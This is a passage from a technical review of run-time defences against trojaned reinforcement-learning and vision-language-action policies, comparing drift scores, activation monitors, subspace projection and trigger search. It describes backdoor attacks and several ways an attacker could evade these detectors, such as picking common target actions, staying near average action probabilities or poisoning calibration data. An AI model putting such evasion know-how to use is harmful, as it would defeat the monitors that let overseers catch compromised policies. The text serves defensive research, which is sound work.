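The defender first records the policy's action probabilities in clean runs. For each action *k*, μₖ is the average probability and σₖ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the probability usually varies. If *p*ₜ,ₖ is the probability of action *k* at time step *t*, the drift score is

*BDS*ₜ = ½ Σₖ ((*p*ₜ,ₖ − μₖ) / (σₖ + ε))²

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero when a probability never varies. Each term in the sum squares the number of standard deviations between the current probability and its average, so rises and falls count alike and large deviations count most.

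Breakout has four actions. Suppose the probability of each action averages 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table gives the drift score for four sets of probabilities.

| Action probabilities | Standard deviations from average | Drift score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 | 1, 0, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 4.5, −1.5, −1.5, −1.5 | 13.5 |
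| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 7.5, −2.5, −2.5, −2.5 | 37.5 |

The drift score averages about 2 over the clean calibration data. By the definition of the standard deviation, each squared term averages 1, so four actions give ½ × 4 = 2. A game with 18 actions would average about 9, so raw drift scores from different games are not comparable.

The drift score works best against a trojan that makes a policy put nearly all its probability on one action when it would normally spread it over several. But some clean policies put nearly all their probability on one action at almost every step, and that action changes over time. For example, a policy might always give one action a probability of 1, moving left 40% of the time, moving right 40%, staying still 15% and firing 5%. Because each action's probability is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is its mean, and the drift score depends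 only on which action the policy chooses.

| Chosen action | Share of clean time steps | Drift score |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 40% | 1.2 |
| Right | 40% | 1.2 |
| Stay | 15% | 3.5 |
| Fire | 5% | 10.3 |

A trojan that forced this policy to fire would be easy to notice, but one that forced it to move left would produce a drift score of 1.2 at every step, below the clean average of 2. An attacker could therefore keep the score low by choosing a common action as the target.

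### From drift scores to a verdict

A clean policy also has unusual moments, so a single high drift score is weak evidence of a trojan. BehaviorGuard summarises a run by its average drift score and by a tail statistic, which is the share of time steps with rare drift scores.

To find out which scores are rare, it uses kernel density estimation. This technique places a small bell-shaped curve on each of *N* recorded scores *b*ᵢ and averages the curves:

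*f*(*b*) = (1/(*Nh*)) Σᵢ *K*((*b* − *b*ᵢ)/*h*)

*K* is the bell curve and *h* sets its width. The density is high where many scores lie close together and low where there are few. For example, if the scores are 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 13.5 and *h* = 1, the density is between 0.22 and 0.27 at the first four scores and 0.08 at 13.5. With a cut-off of 0.1, one of the five time steps is in the tail, so the tail statistic is 20%.

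The real cut-off is the density below which 5% of clean scores fall, so about 5% of the time steps in a typical clean run count as rare. It is unclear which runs should be used to estimate the density. Yu and colleagues set the cut-off from clean runs, but their algorithm as printed estimates the density from the run under test. If all five scores in the example were 13.5, each would have a density of 0.40 and the tail statistic would be zero. A trigger that was active throughout a run could therefore lower the tail statistic while raising the average score. Estimating the density from clean runs would prevent this, because a score of 13.5 would be rare there.

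BehaviorGuard then measures how many standard deviations the average score and the tail statistic lie above their usual values in clean runs. With *z*_BDS and *z*_tail for these two numbers, the combined score is

(*z*_BDS + *z*_tail) / √2

If the average is 3 standard deviations above normal and the tail statistic is 1 standard deviation above, the combined score is about 2.8. BehaviorGuard flags a run if its combined score exceeds the 95th percentile of the scores from clean runs. About one clean run in 20 will therefore be flagged by mistake, and a defender who expects few trojans would want a stricter threshold.

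### Replacing suspicious actions

The action correction uses a separate threshold, the 95th percentile of the drift scores at individual time steps in clean runs. If the score exceeds this threshold five times in a row, BehaviorGuard starts replacing the policy's action with a reference action, with a 50% chance at each step. The reference action is the most common action at the same time step in clean runs.

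Requiring five high scores in a row reduces false alarms. If clean scores were independent, the chance of five given scores all exceeding the threshold would be 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. But neighbouring observations are similar, so high scores tend to cluster and the real chance is probably much higher.

The rule also lets the trojan take a few actions before it is detected. This delay is tolerable in Breakout, where a triggered policy takes 20 to 26 frames to lose a life, but in LavaWorld a policy standing next to lava can end the episode with one bad action.

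### Tests in nine settings

Yu and colleagues tested BehaviorGuard in three kinds of environment. They used four Atari games with the pixel-patch attacks of Kiourti and colleagues. They also used three competitive tasks for two simulated bodies with joints: Sumo, a race called Run to Goal, and You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner has to get past a blocker. The attack on these tasks came from *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021), and an action by the opponent, such as standing still, triggers it. The third kind had teams of cooperating agents trained with the QMIX and COMA algorithms, with particular textures as the trigger.

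The table gives average scores for the Atari games and win rates for the other tasks, over 1,000 episodes each.

| Setting | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 783 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 1,656 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
| Sumo | 33.0% | 15.9% | 36.6% |
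| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 18.8% | 49.7% |
| Cooperative, QMIX | 99.1% | 21.9% | 96.9% |
| Cooperative, COMA | 95.1% | 35.7% | 94.2% |

To compare environments, Yu and colleagues calculated how much of the lost performance the defence recovered, where 1 means full recovery. In Breakout this was (518 − 33)/(445 − 33), or 1.18, and the average over all nine settings was 1.05. Recovery was also high against attacks designed to be harder to find: 1.09 for an attack with tightly limited changes to the rewards, 0.98 for a patch that moved around the four corners of the screen, and 0.95 for sequences of actions by cooperating agents. BIRD and SHINE, two defences that search for the trigger, recovered only 0.64 and 0.72 against the limited-reward attack.

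BehaviorGuard's detection ROC-AUC was above 0.90 in all four Atari games. Its defense there did not depend much on the exact settings. The Atari scores in the table come from the best of four tail thresholds that the researchers tried, but the worst threshold still gave a score of 503 in Breakout. Patches of 3×3, 4×4 and 5×5 pixels gave defended Breakout scores of 518, 534 and 522, but in Space Invaders the defended score fell from 783 with the smallest patch to 652 with the largest.

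The method is also fast. Running 1,000 guarded episodes took 16 minutes, compared with 14 without a defence. Calibration took another 19 minutes, for a total of 35. SHINE needed almost seven hours in total because it reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy.

The defended Breakout score is surprisingly high, at 73 points above the trigger-free score. With 1,000 episodes in each condition, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Yu and colleagues attribute recoveries above 1 to a slight regularising effect. But a reference action depends only on the time step, not on where the ball is. If a trigger with a fixed target action were on screen throughout, almost every action during an intervention would come either from the attacker or from the list of reference actions. That mixture seems unlikely to play better than the undisturbed policy.

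A list of actions indexed by time can work if every episode unfolds the same way. This was true of the original Atari test environment, according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), which tested the Brute, an algorithm that exploits memorised action sequences. The Brute averaged 1,432 points in Space Invaders, but only 148 when the environment repeated the previous action 25% of the time. A neural network policy scored 673 without the repeats and 687 with them.

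The Breakout episodes in the BehaviorGuard tests evidently differed, since their trigger-free scores had a standard deviation of 125. Randomly replacing actions would make them diverge further. Perhaps the trigger appeared only intermittently and the policy played normally in between, or perhaps interrupting the attacker's repeated action in any way helps. Replacing suspicious actions with random ones would be a simple test of whether the reference actions contribute anything.

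### Why trojans widen the scores in Atari and narrow them in competitive games

In the Atari games, clean policies had drift scores in a narrow range, and trojaned policies had more widely spread scores with more extreme values. In Sumo, by contrast, clean policies had widely spread scores and trojaned policies had unusually concentrated ones.

Yu and colleagues attribute this to the stability of the environment. An Atari game presents similar situations repeatedly, so a clean policy behaves consistently and a trojan disrupts that consistency. In a competitive game, a clean policy must respond to whatever its opponent does, so its behaviour varies widely. The trojan replaces these varied responses with a fixed strategy.

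The way the competitive trojan was built supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues first trained a separate policy to lose as quickly as possible, by reversing the reward and adding a penalty for every time step. They then recorded games in which the victim played to win but switched to the losing policy if the opponent gave the trigger. Finally, they trained one network with memory to imitate both behaviours. They wanted a quick defeat because the network's memory of the trigger gradually fades. In Sumo, the losing policy failed after 40 steps on average, compared with 61 for an agent that did nothing. A short routine aimed only at losing plausibly involves less variety than a real contest.

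Concentrated scores are a problem for a detector that looks for high averages and long tails. For competitive tasks, Yu and colleagues therefore added a third measure, the density change rate. It is the average change in density from one time step to the next:

(1/(*T* − 1)) Σₜ |*f*(*BDS*ₜ) − *f*(*BDS*ₜ₋₁)|

Here *T* is the number of time steps and the sum starts at the second one. For the scores 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the density change rate is 0.037. Adding a fifth score of 13.5 raises it to 0.058, because the density drops sharply at the last step. Unlike the average and the tail statistic, this measure depends on the order of the scores.

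The researchers tested its contribution on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered episodes of each competitive task. The last two columns show the share of triggered episodes the detector caught when it flagged 1% of clean ones.

| Task | ROC-AUC without density change rate | ROC-AUC with density change rate alone | ROC-AUC with all measures | Caught without density change rate | Caught with all measures |
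|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 52% | 92% |
| Sumo | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 45% | 88% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 50% | 90% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the abrupt change in behaviour when the trojan activates, but this is probably only part of the reason. One abrupt change contributes little to an average over dozens of steps. Also, in two of the three tasks, Wang and colleagues placed the trigger at the start of the game, which leaves little normal play to compare with.

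The formula suggests another reason. The area under a density curve is always 1, so a narrower curve must be taller. If the distances between all the scores in a run halved and the bandwidth halved too, every density would double, and so would the density change rate. The measure therefore tends to rise when scores become concentrated, as they do under the competitive trojan.

The average and the tail statistic each still had an ROC-AUC of at least 0.80 when used alone. If the trojan had only narrowed the scores around the same average, both should have done no better than chance, so triggered episodes probably had higher average drift as well. The combined score for competitive tasks weights each measure separately, but the published description does not state the weights, so their effect is difficult to judge.

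### A baseline that ignores the observation

The averages μₖ do not depend on what the policy observes, so the drift score cannot distinguish a sensible action from a trojaned one if the action probabilities are the same. Suppose the ball in Breakout is falling far to the left of the paddle, and a clean policy gives moving left a probability of 0.70 and each of the other three actions 0.10. With averages of 0.25 and standard deviations of 0.1, its drift score is 13.5. A trojaned policy that produced the same probabilities when the ball was on the right would also score 13.5, even though it would be moving away from the ball.

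If such moments are common in the clean runs, the standard deviations will be larger and the drift scores lower, which also makes the detector less sensitive to trojans. If they become more common after deployment, the scores will rise without any trigger. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline may need recalibration when opponents change or the policy is updated.

Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, found that unfamiliar surroundings can change action probabilities even without a trojan. They trained each policy on four levels of the platform game CoinRun and kept the eight policies that mastered their levels. They then used the entropy of the action probabilities to distinguish observations in new levels from those in the training levels. The ROC-AUC for the finished policies ranged from 0.52 to 0.76. New levels made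 almost no difference for some policies, but for others the change was large enough that it might interfere with a drift detector.

The drift score also depends on the direction of the change. When every action has the same average and standard deviation, the score is lowest if the policy gives all actions equal probability. The score would therefore fall if a new situation made the policy spread its probability more evenly, or if a trojan caused random behaviour by making all actions equally likely. Kiourti and colleagues trained trojans of this kind by rewarding random actions whenever the trigger was present. Against this attack, BehaviorGuard still raised the Breakout game score with the trigger present from 213 to 495, but its performance was less stable than against trojans with a target action.

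One remedy is to make the baseline depend on the situation. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) did this for adversarial examples in five Atari games in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*. They trained a second network to predict the current frame from earlier frames and actions, then ran the policy on both the real and the predicted frame and measured how much the action probabilities differed. If a ball is on the left in both frames, the policy will prefer to move left in both, so the difference will be small. An adversarial change to the real frame makes the difference large.

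This approach would need adjusting for trojans. Lin and colleagues relied on the fact that adversarial changes designed to fool the policy have little effect on the predictor. But a trojan's trigger can be a visible patch that stays on the screen. A good predictor would learn to copy the patch from earlier frames, so the policy would give the attacker's action the highest probability on both the real and the predicted frame. The comparison might detect the patch when it first appears but miss it afterward.

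Guo and Huang instead judge each action together with the observation that led to it. Their detector, PolicyGuard, trains a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty, on 20,000 clean episodes of the policy under test. The uncertainty is low for pairs of observations and actions that resemble the recorded ones and high for unfamiliar pairs. For example, if the policy moves left only when the ball is on the left in the clean episodes, moving left when the ball is on the right would be unfamiliar.

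The model was built to process complete episodes, but a run-time detector has to evaluate an action before the episode is over. Guo and Huang solve this by joining the episode so far to the endings of recorded clean episodes. They calculate the uncertainty for each artificial episode and average the middle half of the results. Performance was best with more than 64 artificial episodes.

PolicyGuard had an ROC-AUC between 0.84 and 0.87 in Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders and between 0.77 and 0.90 in four competitive tasks. These figures are lower than BehaviorGuard's, but PolicyGuard classifies single time steps, which is harder than classifying whole episodes. Against a more recent attack on Pong and Breakout, it caught 75% to 80% of the compromised steps and flagged about 10% of the normal ones, which is far too many false alarms for most uses.

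Even when the Gaussian process takes the observation into account, a sensible action in an unfamiliar situation makes it uncertain. When Guo and Huang added random noise to the observations, PolicyGuard's performance dropped significantly once the noise magnitude exceeded 0.2.

They also tested an attacker who knows about the detector, a case Yu and colleagues leave to future work. The attacker chose malicious actions close enough to the victim's normal ones that the uncertainty stayed at its usual level. The victim did not learn the trojan when the trigger appeared in up to 40% of the training data. With larger shares, it learned the trojan, but its normal performance fell substantially and the uncertainty rose well above normal. This is encouraging, but it covers only one evasion strategy in two games. A drift score may be easier to evade, because the attacker only has to keep the action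 probabilities near their overall averages, not match them to each situation.

### Policies without action probabilities

The drift score requires a probability for each of a fixed number of actions. Yu and colleagues describe the competitive tasks as having continuous actions, but their conclusion lists continuous actions as future work.

The competitive environments come from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), where the humanoid has 17 joints and the ant has 8. The policy's network outputs an average value for each control, and the actual value is drawn from a bell curve around that average, so the policy has no list of action probabilities to insert into the formula.

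A defender could adapt the score by dividing each joint's range into intervals and calculating the probability of each interval. With five intervals per joint, the defender would track 85 probabilities for the humanoid. Alternatively, the defender could use the network's average value for each joint and measure how far these averages are from normal. The two versions would respond differently to the same trojan, and the published formulas do not specify either. Anyone who wants to reproduce the results for competitive play would have to look in the released code for the method used.

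QMIX agents estimate the value of each action and choose the action with the highest estimate, as described in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Softmax can convert these estimates into probabilities, but the result depends on their scale. Estimates of 2, 1 and 0 give the first action a probability of 0.67, while 20, 10 and 0 give it more than 0.99. The agent makes the same choice in both cases, but its drift scores could be very different.

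### A trojaned policy or an active trigger?

Yu and colleagues expect BehaviorGuard to expose a trojaned policy even when the trigger is absent. However, they introduce their ROC curves as a test of whether it identifies trigger activations, then interpret the same curves as showing that it separates clean policies from trojaned ones.

The test of the density change rate is more explicit, since it compares clean episodes with triggered ones. Its ROC-AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 is evidence that BehaviorGuard detects an active trigger, but it does not establish that a trojaned policy would score higher than a clean one in episodes without the trigger.

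If the defender has only the supplied policy, calibration makes such a result unlikely, because the averages and standard deviations must come from that policy's own trigger-free runs. For example, if the trojan has permanently raised the average probability of moving left from 0.25 to 0.30, calibration sets μ for that action to 0.30, and the shift does not affect the score. The average drift over the calibration runs is half the number of actions for any policy, clean or trojaned.

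A baseline from a different policy, known to be clean, would preserve the shift, but it would also include the ordinary differences between any two clean policies. The defender would have to obtain that second policy, and Yu and colleagues assume that the defender lacks the resources for retraining.

Even the evidence for detecting an active trigger is less clear in the competitive tasks, because a motionless opponent is unusual and might make a clean policy behave oddly too. A useful control would be to show clean policies the same motionless opponent. If their drift scores rose as much as those of trojaned policies, the detector would be responding to the unusual opponent rather than the trojan. Testing policy-level detection would instead require scoring trigger-free episodes from many clean and many trojaned policies against the same baseline.

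## Detecting unusual activations inside the policy

A policy turns an observation into action probabilities through hidden layers of neurons, each of which outputs a number called its activation. A trigger made of ordinary-looking objects can lead to an ordinary-looking action and still produce activations that never occur in trigger-free runs. A run-time detector can look for these activations. One reason to do so is that a trigger can defeat a defence that works on the observation alone.

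### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposed removing the trigger before the policy receives the observation. The method relies on clean observations varying much less than their format allows. In the paper's version of Breakout, an observation is a stack of four 84×84 images, or 28,224 numbers, but some pixels never change and others tend to change together.

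The defender records *n* observations from clean runs and calculates their covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of numbers in an observation varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are independent directions of variation, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the amount of variance in one direction. The *d* directions with the most variance form the safe subspace. During deployment, the defender replaces each observation with its projection, the nearest point in that subspace.

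For example, suppose an observation has three numbers and the third is always 0 in clean runs. If the trigger changes (2, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 5), the projection changes it back to (2, 1, 0), and the policy acts as if the trigger were absent.

This works exactly only if the trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions, and Bharti and colleagues assume that it does. They also assume that the policy performs optimally in the clean environment and that its action probabilities change by at most *L* times the change in the observation. They then prove, with high probability for a large enough *n*, that

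*V*\* − *V* ≤ *L*/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{*d*+1} + … + λ_*D*) + ε

Here *V*\* is the best achievable average return when each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, *V* is the return of the protected policy under attack, and *D* is the number of values in an observation. The first term accounts for the return lost by discarding real variation along with the trigger, and is zero if clean observations never vary in the discarded directions. The second term, ε, comes from estimating the subspace from a limited sample, and halving it takes four times as many observations.

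The bound is loose. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 100, but the factor 1/(1 − γ)² in the first term is 10,000. The bound therefore rules out a total loss only if the rest of that term is below 0.01. The theorem is more useful for identifying which triggers projection can remove than for predicting performance.

The method needed much less data in experiments than the theorem requires. Bharti and colleagues first tested a Boxing policy that reads 32 bytes of the game's memory. Their trigger set an unused byte to 255, which made the policy approach its opponent and take punches without fighting back. Projection restored normal performance with no more than 24 clean observations. In Breakout, the trigger was a 6×6 square that made the paddle stop moving. Projection also worked, but it took about 30,000 observations and a safe subspace of about 20,000 dimensions.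 Each average came from only 20 episodes. The subspace's dimension *d* also mattered, because a small subspace loses details that the policy needs and a large one can preserve the trigger.

### A trigger that projection cannot remove

In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis repeated the Breakout test with a different trigger, a missing tile in the wall at the top of the screen. Projection still worked against a white square in the corner, but did not restore the policy's score when the trigger was the missing tile. Enlarging the safe subspace to 28,000 dimensions made little difference. The calculation also took several days, longer than training the policy.

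Tiles disappear in every normal game, so clean observations vary in those pixels and the safe subspace includes them. The rules of Breakout made the particular gap practically impossible, but a linear subspace cannot represent such a rule. A simplified game with two tiles shows why. Let *A* be 1 if the upper tile is present and 0 if it is gone, and define *B* the same way for the lower tile. The ball must break the lower tile before it can reach the upper one.

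| Upper tile (*A*) | Lower tile (*B*) | When it occurs | max(0, *B* − *A*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Normal play | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Normal play | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | Normal play | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Trigger only | 1 |

Both numbers vary in normal play, so the safe subspace is the whole plane and projection leaves the trigger unchanged. But a single hidden neuron that computes max(0, *B* − *A*), a common type of neuron, outputs zero in normal play and a positive number when the trigger appears. Training a trojan makes neurons like this more likely to develop, because the policy has to distinguish the trigger from normal play to switch behaviour at the right time.

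*ORAN-DEFEND* measures how projection fails as a trigger moves into the safe subspace. The researchers used four published attacks to plant trojans in policies that read 160 measurements from a mobile network. When they confined the trigger to the discarded directions, projection recovered all of the lost return for every attack. They then let the trigger alter the measurements that the policy normally relies on.

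| Attack | Share of the trigger's length outside the safe subspace | Lost return recovered |
|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% |

The distance between an observation and its projection can also serve as a detector. Its ROC-AUC was at least 0.98 for triggers outside the safe subspace, but only 0.52 to 0.62 for the last three attacks in the table.

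However, these triggers could still be removed without access to the policy's activations. The researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, on clean measurements only. Passing the observations through it recovered at least 94% of the lost return for all four attacks. Projection's failure therefore supports nonlinear methods in general, not just those that use activations. The defender already has one nonlinear transformation in the policy's hidden layers, which the attacker has trained to respond to the trigger.

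### Comparing the trigger with the goal

A trojaned policy might produce much the same activations for the trigger as for the goal, because the altered rewards make the trigger attractive just as the ordinary rewards make the goal attractive. A detector that only compared activations with those from clean runs would then find nothing unusual.

Vyas and colleagues tested this possibility in Ashcraft and Karra's version of the lava task, where the trigger is a cross of lava squares. They trained one clean and one trojaned policy with convolutional networks for 60 million frames, and both succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 trigger-free episodes. They then recorded the activations of the actor's 256 neurons for 3,682 observations with the goal in view and 3,219 with the trigger in view, from 1,000 episodes of each kind.

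A Mann–Whitney U test on each neuron checked whether its activations tended to rank higher in one group than in the other. Many neurons differed significantly, and activations were generally more spread out when the trigger was in view. Significance alone is weak evidence here, because about 13 of 256 neurons would pass by chance at the 5% level, and with thousands of observations even tiny differences can pass. Some of the significant neurons had nearly the same median in both groups.

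The two groups of observations also look different, since one contains a green square and the other a cross of lava. Some neurons in any competent policy would respond differently to them. Recording the clean policy's activations in front of the same cross would show how much of the difference comes from the trojan.

### A detector trained on clean episodes

Vyas and colleagues' detector learns a normal range for each neuron from 10,000 trigger-free episodes. One version uses the 2% and 98% quantiles as limits, so about 4% of a neuron's clean activations fall outside its range. The detector counts the out-of-range activations and flags the episode if the count exceeds a threshold. The researchers combined three lower limits with three upper limits to make nine versions, and tried thresholds from 1 to 80 for each.

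The best version, which used the 2% and 98% limits, flagged 92% of episodes with the trigger and 3% of those without it. Most of the nine versions had an ROC-AUC above 0.95. The highest was 0.98, although the paper's introduction gives 0.96.

The best version's F1 score was 0.94. F1 is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct. Its true and false positive rates would give a score of 0.94 if half of the episodes contained the trigger, but only 0.38 if one episode in 100 did.

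A defender can calculate the normal ranges without seeing a trigger, but choosing the best of 720 combinations of limits and thresholds requires triggered episodes. A defender without such episodes would have to set the threshold from clean ones, for example at a count that only 3% of them exceed. This would probably work nearly as well, since most versions had similar ROC-AUCs. It is less clear whether a defender could choose the same neurons. The detector monitors 64 neurons, while the statistical comparison covers 256. If the researchers picked those 64 because they responded strongly to the trigger, the detector's accuracy depended on information that a defender would not have.

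The accuracy figures are for whole episodes, but a useful alarm has to come before the policy enters the lava. The trigger is in view for about three observations per recorded episode, so there may be only a few steps in which to intervene.

All the evidence for this detector comes from one trojaned policy, one environment and one shape of trigger, so it cannot establish that activations reveal triggers in general. Vyas and colleagues used Breakout only to test projection, and the missing tile there is a counterexample showing that projection does not stop every realistic trigger. They did not report using the detector on the missing tile or projection on the lava cross, so their results do not directly compare the two methods.

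### What activations add and what they cost

A policy's last layer usually calculates the logits as *z* = *Wh* + *b*, where *h* is the list of activations in the last hidden layer and *W* and *b* are fixed weights. If there are 256 activations and three actions, the action probabilities depend on only two differences between logits, so the activations can change in at least 254 independent directions without affecting the probabilities.

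This extra information could help in cases that a drift score misses, such as when a LavaWorld policy moves forward with equal confidence towards the goal and towards the trigger. The activations could also change as soon as the trigger comes into view, a few steps before the policy does anything unusual.

An attacker who knows about the detector might be able to avoid it by penalising out-of-range activations during training. Vyas and colleagues did not test their detector against an attacker who adapts to it. Because the detector checks each neuron separately, it can also miss a combination of activations that never occurs in clean runs if each activation is within its normal range. This gap is similar to the one in the two-tile game.

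The main drawback is that the defender must be able to read the hidden layers at every time step, which is impossible if the supplier provides a sealed program, as *ORAN-DEFEND* assumes. Neither *BehaviorGuard* nor the detector of Guo and Huang needs this access. Activation monitoring does not necessarily need more data, since Vyas and colleagues used half as many clean episodes as Guo and Huang. It also adds little computation, because the detector only compares each activation with two limits.

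The calibration data must come from the environment where the policy will run and must be free of triggers. When triggers contaminated 10% of the calibration data in *ORAN-DEFEND*, projection recovered 0% of the return against BadRL, down from 99.9%. Quantile limits have a similar weakness, because if triggered observations make up more than 2% of the calibration data, the normal range can expand to include the activations the detector is supposed to catch.

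### Extensions to robot policies

In 2026, researchers extended activation monitoring to vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually train these policies on recorded demonstrations rather than by trial and error, but an attacker can plant the same kind of trojan in them.

These networks divide an image into small patches and calculate a separate list of activations for each patch at every layer. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) converts each list into a measure of uncertainty. In clean runs, uncertainty varies across the scene. In the two attacks they studied, the trigger made it nearly uniform in late layers and unusually scattered in the first. The detector sets its alarm threshold from clean runs. After an alarm, it masks small regions of the image to find one that returns the uncertainty pattern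 to normal when masked, then paints over that region. Against the BadVLA attack, this raised the robot's success rate with the trigger present from 0% to between 84% and 98% on four sets of simulated tasks.

The signature was much weaker for other attacks. *TMT* (2026) compares 11 detectors, each fitted to clean runs of three tasks and tested on other tasks. Fu and colleagues' detector caught every BadVLA run and flagged 0.6% of clean ones. Against GoBA, which makes the robot pursue an object of the attacker's choice, it caught 18% of triggered runs and flagged 51% of clean ones. It caught 0.4% of runs with DropVLA, which makes the robot open its gripper. BadVLA's training deliberately separates the network's internal representations of triggered and clean images, which probably makes the attack unusually easy for this kind of detector to catch.

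*TMT* proposes a detector that uses two signals. The first is how unusual the activations are as they enter the main network. The second is the error in predicting how they change from one layer to the next. The table shows the share of triggered runs detected using each signal, both when the defender had clean runs of the same tasks and when they did not.

| Attack | Entering activations, same tasks | Entering activations, new tasks | Layer-to-layer changes, same tasks | Layer-to-layer changes, new tasks |
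|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GoBA | 95.4% | 0.6% | 88.8% | 83.4% |
| DropVLA | 100% | 15.2% | 72.0% | 73.6% |

On new tasks, the layer-to-layer changes still helped detect GoBA, but the entering activations were almost useless. This suggests that a trojan can affect how a network processes an image more consistently than it affects the network's first representation of that image. Using both signals, the detector flagged 8.6% of clean runs in this test.

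These results assume that the defender has already encountered the attack once. The detector monitors the change between one pair of layers, which it chooses after the first signal has flagged a triggered run on a familiar task. If the trigger first appeared on an unfamiliar task, the detector could not choose the pair this way.

The researchers also tested GoBA on a real robot arm. They used clean runs of two tasks for fitting and 30 runs of each of two other tasks for testing. Their detector and a simple novelty detector that used only the robot's physical state both caught every triggered run without a false alarm, so access to the hidden layers brought no benefit in that test. In the simulated tasks, the same novelty detector had caught fewer than 1% of GoBA runs.

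## Searching for the trigger and watching returns fall

A defender can search for an input that makes the policy fail and measure how far the return drops, rather than wait for the trigger to appear. A successful search gives the defender both a verdict on the policy and an input that reproduces the failure.

### Training an opponent to find the trigger

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) searches for the opponent's moves that activate *BACKDOORL* trojans in competitive games. The defender knows neither the moves nor how many there are. The attack's default trigger lasts 25 time steps, and a humanoid opponent sets 17 joint controls at each step, so one candidate sequence has 425 numbers.

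PolicyCleanse trains a second policy to play the opponent and rewards it for the losses of the policy under test, which stays fixed. The defender has to run the policy under test and observe its rewards, but does not need its weights or value estimates. Each training episode has a performing phase and an observing phase. In the performing phase, the search policy moves for *N* steps, where *N* is 10 for humanoids and 40 for four-legged "ants". In the observing phase, it stands idle for 50 steps while the policy under test carries on. The search policy maximises

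Σₜ −γᵗ*R*(*t*) + γᴺ*B*, with the sum running from *t* = 0 to *N* − 1

Here *R*(*t*) is the reward of the policy under test at step *t*, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. *B* is 1,000 if the policy under test does abnormally badly in the observing phase and −1,000 otherwise.

The observing phase is necessary because a trojaned policy takes time to fail. Guo and colleagues compared the attacker's losing policy with a normal one while the opponent moved at random. The two were hard to tell apart at the first step, but their cumulative rewards clearly differed after about 40 steps. For example, if a normal policy collects 1 point per step, and a failing one does the same for 10 steps but then loses 1 point per step, both have 10 points after 10 steps. After 40 steps, the normal policy has 40 points and the failing one has −20, a gap too large to mistake for random variation. In a test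 on humanoids, detection accuracy rose with the length of the observing phase and peaked at 50 steps.

Keeping the opponent idle also helps distinguish a trojan from an ordinary defeat. A strong opponent can put a clean policy in trouble, but the policy has a chance to recover once the opponent goes idle.

For humanoids, "abnormally badly" means that the agent falls over. For ants, the defender first runs the policy 500 times against an idle opponent and records its losses, meaning its returns with the sign reversed. The threshold is

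median + 4 × 1.4826 × MAD

where MAD is the median distance of the losses from their own median. If the policy usually collects 100 points and the MAD is 10, a sequence counts as a trigger only if the return drops below about 41. With normally distributed returns, this would happen by chance about once in 30,000 runs. The threshold has to be strict because a search makes thousands of attempts and would otherwise turn up false triggers by luck.

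The researchers tested 50 trojaned and 50 clean agents in each of four games and classified all of them correctly. They repeated the search from 500 random starting conditions, or seeds, and called an agent trojaned if any search found a trigger. A single search succeeded at least 11.6% of the time for trojaned ants and 36.6% for trojaned humanoids, and no search found a trigger in a clean agent. At an 11.6% success rate, 25 independent searches have a 95% chance of finding a trigger.

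This perfect result is less conclusive than it looks. The trojaned agents all had networks with memory, but the clean agents in three of the four games did not. A policy without memory cannot keep failing because of its opponent's earlier moves, unless those moves left it in a bad position, so these agents were easy to identify as clean. In the fourth game, Sumo, the trojaned agents were so fragile that even an untrained search policy could trigger them. Clean agents trained by imitation with the same type of network as the trojaned ones would be a better control.

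### Planning a sequence of moves

*Plan2Cleanse* (May 2026) uses the same signal without training an opponent. It looks directly for the moves *a*₁, …, *a*_T that maximise

E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹(−*r*ₜ) ]

where *r*ₜ is the reward of the policy under test at step *t*. The method is Monte Carlo tree search, which many game-playing programs use. Each node of the tree is a state of the game and each branch is a possible move by the opponent. The program follows the most promising branches, adds a new move, simulates what happens next and updates the scores of the moves that led there.

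A board game has a finite list of legal moves, but a joint control can take any value in a range. Plan2Cleanse therefore samples some moves at random from the whole range and others from the region closer to the most damaging move so far than to any other move tried. For example, suppose a move is a single number between −1 and 1, and the search has tried −0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. If 0.2 did the most damage, the region runs from −0.15 to 0.5. If the search then samples 0.4 and it does even more damage, the region shrinks to between 0.3 and 0.6.

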